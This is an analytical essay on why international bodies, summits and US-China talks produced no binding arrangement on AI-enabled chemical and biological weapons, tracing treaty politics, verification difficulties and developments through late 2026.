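Developers' assessments have since moved further towards concern about capable groups. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It did not think the model had crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. In the 2024 o1 system card, OpenAI also found that its model helped experts more than beginners. Anthropic was judging its own product, but a company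 has little commercial reason to exaggerate how dangerous its model would be without safeguards.

The new assessment strengthens the case for testing the largest models before release and protecting their weights from theft. It gives much less support to rules meant to stop ordinary users from learning biology. The evidence on chemical weapons remains poor because the most informative experiment covered only biology.

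The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments risk adopting useless rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. No laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models has come to light. Hong and colleagues finished collecting their data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had released stronger models. A government that insists on evidence from such trials will usually be relying on results for models that newer ones have already surpassed.

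## What had international bodies done about AI by September 2024?

By September 2024, AI had come up in most of the international bodies that deal with chemical and biological weapons, and governments had discussed its dangers at several AI summits. But none of these discussions had produced a binding obligation on AI-enabled chemical and biological threats, and no body had a mandate to negotiate one.

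A mandate sets out what member states allow a body to do. The body can often study a subject or hold a conference on it under its ordinary powers, but it can't write new rules for its members without their agreement.

### The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons

The OPCW had done more about AI than any other weapons body. Blum's chapter for Reinhold and colleagues describes three main activities. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, was looking into what AI meant for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The organisation had also launched a research challenge to find ways of using AI in its own work, and was planning a global conference for October 2024.

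The OPCW didn't need a new mandate to work on AI, because the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its members to review scientific developments and provides for the Scientific Advisory Board. But the board can only advise, so its work on AI imposed no duties.

Much of the programme concerned how AI could support the convention. The October conference, which the OPCW and Morocco hosted in Rabat, was officially about the role of AI in "advancing the implementation" of the convention. Blum suggests that AI could improve chemical analysis, help identify who carried out an attack, and find patterns in governments' declarations that point to cheating. These uses would help inspectors, but they wouldn't stop a chatbot or a design tool from helping someone make a weapon.

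The treaty's members discussed emerging technologies again at their annual conference in November 2024, which 152 of them attended. In its account of the conference, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reports decisions only on the OPCW's budget and staff pensions.

According to Blum, Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, took a personal interest in AI. In 2025, a temporary working group of the Scientific Advisory Board began studying AI, which gave the subject a more lasting place in the OPCW's work than a single conference could. Arias's term ended in July 2026, and his successor, Sabrina Dallafior, will have to decide what to do with the group's advice. She can make proposals to the members, but only they can accept new obligations.

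### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC's members first gave AI serious consideration in the summer of 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, at a meeting that reviewed developments in science and technology. Lentzos, in her chapter for Reinhold and colleagues, describes the interest at that stage as a "slow trickle". The members had met to exchange views, and no rules on AI followed.

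The BWC's members came closer to a negotiating mandate in 2022, when their review conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. UNODA describes the group's task as developing specific and effective measures, "including possible legally binding measures". The group's seven subjects included compliance and verification, national implementation, and scientific and technological developments.

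AI was not one of the seven topics, though members could raise it under science and technology. The group could only recommend measures, which the treaty's members would then have to adopt. In theory it could have begun work on a new agreement on AI and biological weapons, but nobody had asked it to write one. When it met in August 2024, it was still trying to agree on much more basic improvements.

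The most relevant proposal was a mechanism for reviewing science and technology. The BWC has no equivalent of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, and the mechanism would have made AI a regular agenda item. In December 2024, the chair proposed that members hold a special conference to create it, along with a second mechanism for international cooperation and assistance. The group works by consensus, so one member's objection blocked the proposal.

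The group met twice more in 2025 without settling the matter. In June 2024, the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls, had looked forward to the two mechanisms. It was still encouraging progress on them in its June 2026 statement. The BWC's next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

### The Security Council's committee and the Australia Group

The 1540 Committee was reluctant to discuss controls on new technologies, as Wuchte complained. Yet it seems the natural place to discuss terrorists' use of AI, because it oversees the UN resolution on keeping weapons from non-state actors. In 2016, the Security Council had also asked it to take note of how such actors might exploit rapid advances in science and technology.

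Blum expected the political climate to stall any attempt to revise the resolution, leaving room only for small improvements in the committee's routine work. The committee has made no known decision on AI, but it could still act, since its mandate runs until November 2032.

The Australia Group discussed AI in June 2024 but did not announce a control on it. The chair's statement (Australia Group, 2024) reported two other steps that could matter for AI later. Members updated the factors they consider when adding an item to their control lists, so that the lists could adapt to new technologies. They also discussed how to control "intangible" transfers, such as sending know-how abroad by email. A government that wanted to restrict exports of a dangerous model would need both a list entry that covers the model and a way to control its electronic transfer.

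When the members met again in Sydney in July 2025, the Australia Group (2025) said that discussing emerging technology was part of its normal work. In June 2026, the Australia Group (2026) reported that members had discussed AI and "noted both its benefits and risks". They also updated the control lists that year, but the chair's statement mentioned no entry for AI. This is slow progress for an informal group that can change its lists without negotiating a treaty.

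### What governments and companies signed

Outside the weapons bodies, governments and companies accepted several documents on AI between November 2023 and September 2024, but only the Council of Europe's convention was a treaty.

| Document | Date | Who accepted it | What it names | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Risks in biotechnology | None |
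| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies | Severe risks in general | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Chemical and biological weapons | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | September 2024 | Nine countries and the EU signed on the first day | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on states that ratify it, once in force |
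| Blueprint for Action on military AI | September 2024 | 63 countries | Weapons of mass destruction | None |
| Pact for the Future | September 2024 | UN General Assembly | Chemical and biological weapons, and AI, in separate passages | None |

### From Bletchley to Seoul

Shortly before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak warned that AI could make it easier to build biological weapons. In the summit's declaration (AI Safety Summit, 2023), governments said they were especially concerned about risks "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology" and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they did not mention weapons or chemistry.

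The Bletchley Declaration was broader than most AI laws in that its description of frontier AI included "relevant specific narrow AI" with harmful capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This could cover a powerful biological design tool. The declaration also had unusually wide support. China and the United States endorsed it, and the UK government listed Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia among the other supporters.

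Governments named chemical and biological weapons six months later, at the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it were able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with the "development, production, acquisition or use of chemical or biological weapons", or their means of delivery. This is the clearest intergovernmental statement on the subject from before September 2024, and it treats the two kinds of weapon equally.

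The ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with existing law, including the two weapons conventions and Resolution 1540, but did not promise to stop such a model from reaching the public. They recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks "in our respective jurisdictions", so each country would decide what to require of developers. The passage on weapons covers only help to non-state actors, although governments have run the largest weapons programmes.

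The most practical part of the statement concerned thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* announced that 27 nations would work together on these, including for "building biological and chemical weapons". The ministers were more cautious in the statement itself, writing that they "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit. An agreed threshold would have been valuable because national regulators could have copied it into law.

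China did not join the ministerial statement. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook, Palayer and Bruun (2025) say the reasons are unclear but mention speculation that the summit could be seen as promoting a Western-centric view. Brazil, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign the statement either.

### The companies' commitments

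The companies went further in Seoul than the ministers did. Sixteen of them, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. One of the sixteen, Zhipu.ai, is Chinese, so China had some part in the Seoul agreements even though its government didn't join the ministerial statement.

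The commitments do not name chemical or biological weapons, but a company that listed severe risks honestly would almost have to include them. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published policies that covered these weapons. The commitments' weakness is that each company chooses its own thresholds and judges its own models, and no authority can enforce them.

Governments did not take responsibility for the commitments either. In their Seoul declaration, the leaders of the participating countries "note" the commitments, a word diplomats use to acknowledge something without endorsing it.

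Ten countries and the EU also agreed in Seoul to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The agreement led to a network of government AI safety institutes, which first met in the United States in November 2024. The network can help governments compare their tests for dangerous capabilities, but it has no power over developers.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, focused much less on these dangers. Its main declaration covered subjects such as access to AI, jobs and energy use, and did not mention chemical or biological weapons. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. Most of the companies that made commitments in Seoul had published a safety framework by the time of the Paris summit. The following summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, concentrated on the economic and social benefits of AI. Neither summit produced the common thresholds the ministers had hoped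 for.

The scientific side of the process lasted better. In Seoul, experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented an interim report on the safety of advanced AI. It grew into the *International AI Safety Report*.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The first binding international treaty on AI opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It was drafted by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU were among those that signed on the first day.

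The treaty requires its members to make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must adopt measures to identify and reduce the risks, and consider whether some uses of AI need a ban. The treaty doesn't mention chemical or biological weapons, and its drafters had other problems in mind, such as discrimination and election interference. A lawyer could still argue that its requirements cover AI that helps people make these weapons, since a poison gas attack violates the right to life.

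The treaty's exclusions make this argument harder to make. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. Governments also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, provided those activities respect international law. The treaty also mostly excludes research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, although the best time to test a model for dangerous abilities is before its release. For private companies, each government can either apply the treaty's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures".

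In September 2024, the treaty was not yet in force because it needed five ratifications and had none. Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed it in 2025, which made it more global, but the text still contained nothing specific on weapons.

### Military AI and weapons of mass destruction

A separate series of summits dealt with military AI. The second, held in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, drew delegates from more than 90 countries, according to the Carnegie Council. It was also one of the few places where American and Chinese officials met to discuss military AI.

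The summit's outcome document, a Blueprint for Action published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, contains one sentence on these weapons. In it, the endorsing countries stressed the need to stop AI from being used "to contribute to the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction", a term that includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The sentence covers both governments and terrorists, so it is broader than the ministerial statement of May, but it includes no measures for preventing such use. The rest of that paragraph in the Blueprint is about keeping humans in control.

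China attended but did not endorse the document, and neither did India or Israel. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reports that the organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Several of the countries most able to build such weapons had therefore not accepted this sentence, even though it was non-binding.

The Netherlands and South Korea, which had started the summits, then took the subject to the UN General Assembly. In December 2024, the assembly adopted their resolution on military AI by 159 votes to two, with Russia and North Korea against. Palayer and Bruun note that the resolution follows the spirit of the Blueprint but leaves out weapons of mass destruction. It asked the UN secretary-general to collect and publish governments' views on military AI.

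Support for the summits had weakened by February 2026, when Spain hosted the third one in A Coruña. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

### The Pact for the Future

On 22 September 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a set of political promises on subjects from peace to digital technology. According to UNODA, countries committed themselves to a world free of chemical and biological weapons and promised to develop effective measures against biological weapons, "including possible legally binding measures". The biological weapons promise largely repeated the working group's task in more general terms, and it did not set a date or start any talks.

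The Pact's promises on AI and weapons are in a different passage, on autonomous weapons, military uses of AI and cooperation on new technologies. The Pact does not connect the two passages, though a diplomat could have combined them into a proposal on AI-enabled biological weapons.

The Global Digital Compact, a document attached to the Pact, promised an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 and confined them to non-military matters. The panel can still examine how civilian chatbots and design tools might help terrorists, but it can only provide evidence, and the dialogue is only a forum for discussion.

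A group of government experts working under a treaty on conventional weapons had a task much closer to negotiation, but it concerned autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement. The group had a three-year mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The treaty's members had been discussing these weapons since 2013, and by the end of 2024 they hadn't agreed on a definition. In July 2024, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding agreement on the weapons by the end of 2026.

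## Why had no international body begun a new arms control arrangement?

By September 2024, no government appears to have formally proposed a new arms control arrangement. Most governments thought the existing treaties already banned the weapons, and most of the bodies that could have negotiated something new needed every member's agreement to start talks. Nobody had a reliable way to check whether a country was keeping a promise about AI. There had also been very little time, since ChatGPT was less than two years old and governments had taken more than a decade to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention.

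### The weapons were already illegal

Many officials and experts saw no need for a new ban. James Lewis, a technology specialist writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that AI is not itself a weapon and that governments could best deal with its effect on weapons by amending existing agreements. He thinks the world may never need a separate agreement on AI.

Patrick and Barton (2024) were more worried than Lewis, but they also turned first to an existing treaty. In *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, they found no integrated global framework for the dangers of bioengineering, only an untidy collection of treaties, organisations and industry groups. They wanted international guardrails to stop AI systems from helping people make biological weapons, but the first of their two immediate priorities was to strengthen the BWC with more staff, better monitoring and penalties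 for countries that break it.

Nobody drafted a new prohibition because it would have repeated existing ones. Designing a nerve agent with AI, for example, was already forbidden.

The existing bans don't explain why nobody tried to add to them. The Geneva Protocol had prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war since 1925, but governments still negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also banned possession and required declarations and inspections. They could have done something similar for AI, for instance by agreeing to require developers to test their models.

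### How the Biological Weapons Convention failed to get inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention was the obvious place to negotiate on AI and biology, but its members had been arguing for decades about its lack of inspections. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly built a very large biological weapons programme, which other countries learned about from defectors.

In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol on verification. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and admit visitors, and would have created an organisation to run the system. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the talks collapsed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) attributes the American decision to concerns about proprietary information. American officials also doubted that the inspections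 would catch a country determined to cheat. Both objections apply at least as strongly to AI, where a leading company's model weights are among its most valuable secrets.

The members didn't seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) describes three camps in the group. China, Iran and Russia wanted a single, legally binding agreement that everyone accepts, much like the 2001 draft. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU preferred to improve existing measures one at a time, though they were open to making some of them binding. A large and varied set of other countries was willing to consider either approach.

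The camps also disagreed about what inspectors should look for. Russia proposed listing pathogens and equipment and using quantities to test compliance. Most Western members reject this because the treaty bans agents based on their purpose. AI makes the Russian approach look worse, since a newly designed agent would not be on the list.

The working group had 60 days of meetings over four years. It set aside eight of them for science and technology, to cover AI and every other development in biology. Money was also a problem, because the proposed science mechanism needed more staff and meetings, and some countries said they could not support any increase in their payments.

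Russia worsened relations among the treaty's members in 2022 by accusing the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity in Ukrainian laboratories. The UN Security Council rejected Russia's call for an investigation. Littlewood and Lentzos nevertheless count the accusation among the events that led members to discuss verification again, perhaps because the treaty had no accepted way to settle such a dispute.

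The BWC's troubles are probably the main reason there was no arrangement for biology. Countries that could not agree on a scientific advisory panel were unlikely to agree on rules for AI. Those troubles explain much less about chemistry, because the CWC's members try to reach consensus but can settle many questions by a two-thirds vote, as they did in 2021 when they suspended some of Syria's rights. They could have outvoted an objector to a modest programme on AI. Amending the treaty is much harder, because one vote against an amendment defeats it.

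### The deadlocked Conference on Disarmament

Governments could also have gone to the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent negotiating forum of 65 countries in Geneva. It completed the CWC in 1992 and did most of the work on a nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, but has negotiated nothing since. Members need consensus even to adopt a programme of work, and they have disagreed for decades about which subject to negotiate first.

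A related proposal has existed since March 2016, when Russia suggested a convention on chemical terrorism and soon extended it to biological terrorism. Countries that joined would have had to criminalize such attacks and cooperate in prosecuting the attackers. The proposal wasn't about AI, but it would presumably have covered a terrorist who used a chatbot.

The United States and its allies replied that the two weapons treaties, Resolution 1540 and an existing convention on terrorist bombings already covered most of what Russia proposed. They also had reason to distrust Russia, which was then protecting the Syrian government, itself a user of chemical weapons. Many members suspected that Russia wanted to divert attention from Syria. So the one forum with a relevant draft couldn't begin work on it.

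Governments can get round a consensus rule. When India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in 1996, its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. The treaty has still not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines negotiated a treaty outside the UN forums in 1997, but China, Russia and the United States never joined. A treaty on AI without China and the United States would leave out most of the leading developers.

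### The Security Council

The 1540 Committee missed an opportunity by being reluctant to discuss new technologies, but it could not have done much by itself. It helps countries carry out Resolution 1540 and cannot add to their obligations. It has the same 15 members as the Security Council and works by consensus.

The UN Security Council has more power than any of the other bodies. It had imposed Resolution 1540 without a treaty, and it could in principle order all governments to make AI developers test for chemical and biological dangers. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. After the invasion of Ukraine, these five would have found it hard to agree on such an ambitious order, and several governments had already complained in 2004 that the council was acting like a world legislature.

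### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms control is easiest for things that are large, rare and hard to hide. Under START I, a nuclear treaty, the United States and Russia watched each other's missiles by satellite. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors could also stay at certain facilities continuously and check every vehicle big enough to carry a controlled item. The International Atomic Energy Agency can look for nuclear plants because every nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium.

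Chemical weapons are harder to find because ordinary factories use many of the same ingredients and equipment. A CWC member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at about 12 hours' notice, and the accused country cannot refuse it. No member had requested one by September 2024.

Verification is even harder for biological weapons. Lewis recalls that early discussions even considered restrictions on breweries, since weapons makers could use the same equipment. He also mentions an American attack on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which followed satellite images and a soil sample that seemed to show weapons work. He describes the suspected weapons as biological, but the American claim concerned an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. In either case, such evidence is easy to misread when inspectors cannot enter the site.

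An AI model is a file, so a government that promised to destroy a dangerous model could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a portable drive. Inspectors would also have trouble deciding what broke the rules, because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory might use the same protein model.

The training of a very large model is easier to detect than the model itself. Training takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could probably find the buildings and count the chips. This wouldn't work for small design tools such as RoseTTAFold, which can be trained on eight chips, because inspectors couldn't find every room that contains that many.

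Private ownership of most of the models is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because CWC inspectors already visit private chemical companies under rules that protect trade secrets. But much would depend on whether the AI companies wanted inspections. The American chemical industry supported the CWC, while American drug companies resisted the proposed BWC protocol.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that any international agreement on AI will probably need effective verification. That seems too strong. The BWC has 190 members but no inspections, and governments don't need inspectors to warn each other about a dangerous model or compare their tests. The difficulty of verification explains why nobody could offer a strong treaty, but governments could still have agreed on something weaker.

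### Disagreement about the danger

Lewis thinks an agreement must begin with a shared perception of the threat. The Cuban Missile Crisis frightened American and Soviet leaders into nuclear arms control, and many of them also remembered the Second World War. Nobody had used AI to carry out a chemical or biological attack, and the experiments available in 2024 had not established how much AI would help an attacker.

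The sceptics also disagreed with each other. Lentzos argued that biological weapons were hard to make. Lewis wrote that they were easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. If he is right, a chatbot that helped with the laboratory work would not remove the main obstacle.

Lewis also overstates how rarely anyone has used biological weapons. He counts only an attack on salad bars and one on a subway, and the subway attack used sarin, a chemical weapon. Patrick and Barton mention several cases that he leaves out, including Japan's biological warfare in the 1930s and 1940s and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. His broader point, that such attacks are uncommon and often go wrong, is still reasonable.

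The dispute over the size of the risk explains the lack of urgency better than it does the lack of an arrangement. Ministers at the Seoul summit had already accepted that AI might help someone make these weapons, and they could have promised more without settling that dispute.

### Other subjects came first

Diplomats who worked on AI and weapons mostly focused on issues other than chemical and biological weapons, such as autonomous weapons. In 2023, the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which calls for legal reviews and safeguards against unintended behaviour, according to Reinhold and colleagues. American and Chinese officials were also concerned about AI in nuclear command, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The AI summits covered AI safety in general.

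There is some evidence that this took time and people away from the biological weapons talks. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes that many delegations to the BWC have limited staff, and in Geneva the same diplomats often cover several treaties. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the BWC working group, also took part in the autonomous weapons talks in November 2026.

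But the autonomous weapons talks also show that attention is not enough to produce binding rules. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, and that most countries supported work towards a treaty. The forum works by consensus, however, and on 21 November its members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. The same effort on AI-enabled chemical and biological weapons might well have produced no binding rules either.

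### Rivalry between the United States and China

In October 2022, the United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) argued that American policymakers wanted to contain China by denying it the technology, but would need its help to limit the dangers of AI. The article expressed doubt that the United States could persuade China to build a new system of controls while enforcing the chip restrictions against it.

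Each country could also suspect the other of negotiating for advantage. Lewis warns that China might enter talks to slow American progress. He recalls that in conventional arms talks, China proposed limits that would cover American weapons but not its own. Chinese officials could make a similar accusation, since the chip controls were openly meant to preserve an American lead.

The rivalry strengthens nearly every other explanation, because it makes consensus harder to reach, a veto more likely and inspections less welcome. It is probably less of an obstacle to agreement on terrorism than on military AI, because neither government gains if a terrorist gets a nerve agent.

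### What people proposed

The most promising proposal built on that shared interest. The Diplomat's *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue* (March 2024) urged China and the United States to begin their planned talks by discussing AI systems that could help terrorists build chemical and biological weapons. The two governments can hold talks without the consent of 190 countries, and they can compare tests or exchange warnings without letting inspectors into each other's laboratories.

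American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but their talks covered AI risks in general. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the meeting produced no agreement. Even a deal between the two would not have covered the many design tools made in other countries.

The Strategist article proposed that the Australia Group add large language models and other AI tools to its work on export controls. This would avoid the problem of inspections, because each government licenses its own exports. It also wouldn't require China and Russia to agree, but the controls would then look like another Western restriction on China. Like other export controls, they would exempt published information and wouldn't apply to users in the supplier's own country.

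Lewis considered a political pledge alongside the BWC, in which governments would promise not to use AI in research to develop advanced biological weapons. Leaders could make the pledge without negotiating a treaty or a system of inspections. But the governments that matter most had already promised in the BWC not to develop biological weapons, and the pledge would repeat that promise with AI added. It would also do nothing about companies or terrorists. Lewis thought China, Russia and the United States were unlikely to agree even to this.

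Lewis's other option is a set of performance thresholds. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an export control group, uses a missile's range and payload to decide what its members should restrict. Similar thresholds for AI would specify what a model must be able to do before controls apply. Lewis says nobody understands AI well enough to write thresholds that would last. The AI summits failed to produce common ones, which suggests that he is right for now.

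Littlewood and Lentzos raise the possibility of a more flexible BWC, in which countries could opt in to only the measures they support. Willing members could then start work on AI without waiting for the others. However, China, Iran and Russia accept only procedures that all members have agreed, so the flexible system might itself need their consent. Willing countries could still cooperate outside the treaty, but they would probably be the ones that already trust one another.

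### What has changed since September 2024

None of the later developments amounts to a negotiation on AI-enabled chemical and biological weapons. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. This was the most surprising development, because the United States had blocked the last serious attempt to add inspections to the treaty. According to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, American diplomats then used a General Assembly committee to invite other countries to join the initiative.

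The initiative would use AI to detect violations of the BWC, and it would not restrict AI models. Software might find suspicious patterns in trade records, scientific papers or satellite images, but someone would still have to visit the suspected site to check, and the BWC gives nobody the right to do so. No draft agreement or detailed design for the system has become public.

The BWC working group is at least negotiating a text. In 2025 its members moved from general debate to drafting, but procedural disputes kept them from adopting a final report. NTI found "measurable progress" at the August 2026 session, especially on how the proposed science mechanism would report to members. Members still disagreed about transfers of biological materials and technology. Some countries want to make these transfers easier, while others want to keep the right to restrict them. Members had five days of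 negotiation left. If they reach an agreement, it will put AI on the treaty's agenda regularly but will not set rules for it.

Talks between China and the United States have moved faster. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a Beijing summit in May 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he left chip export controls out of the proposal, which probably made it easier to discuss. Trump and Xi agreed to set up the alert channel at their summit that month.

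The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expect the channel to deal with accidents and cyberattacks, such as an AI agent that breaks into computers or shuts down a hospital. One of them, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, also includes deliberate attacks that use AI, which could include a chemical or biological attack. Another, the consultant Paul Triolo, points out that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents.

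In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The leading American developers already test for chemical and biological dangers, and the two governments could compare those tests without a treaty. But neither government is known to have named chemical or biological weapons as a subject for the dialogue.

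Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The rivalry continued throughout, and China objected when the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips three days before the meeting.

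China, Russia and the United States also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) says the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Lewis had said that a pledge on AI and biological weapons would need support from the leaders of these same three countries. They have now shown that they can issue a declaration together, but its reported commitments are about nuclear weapons.
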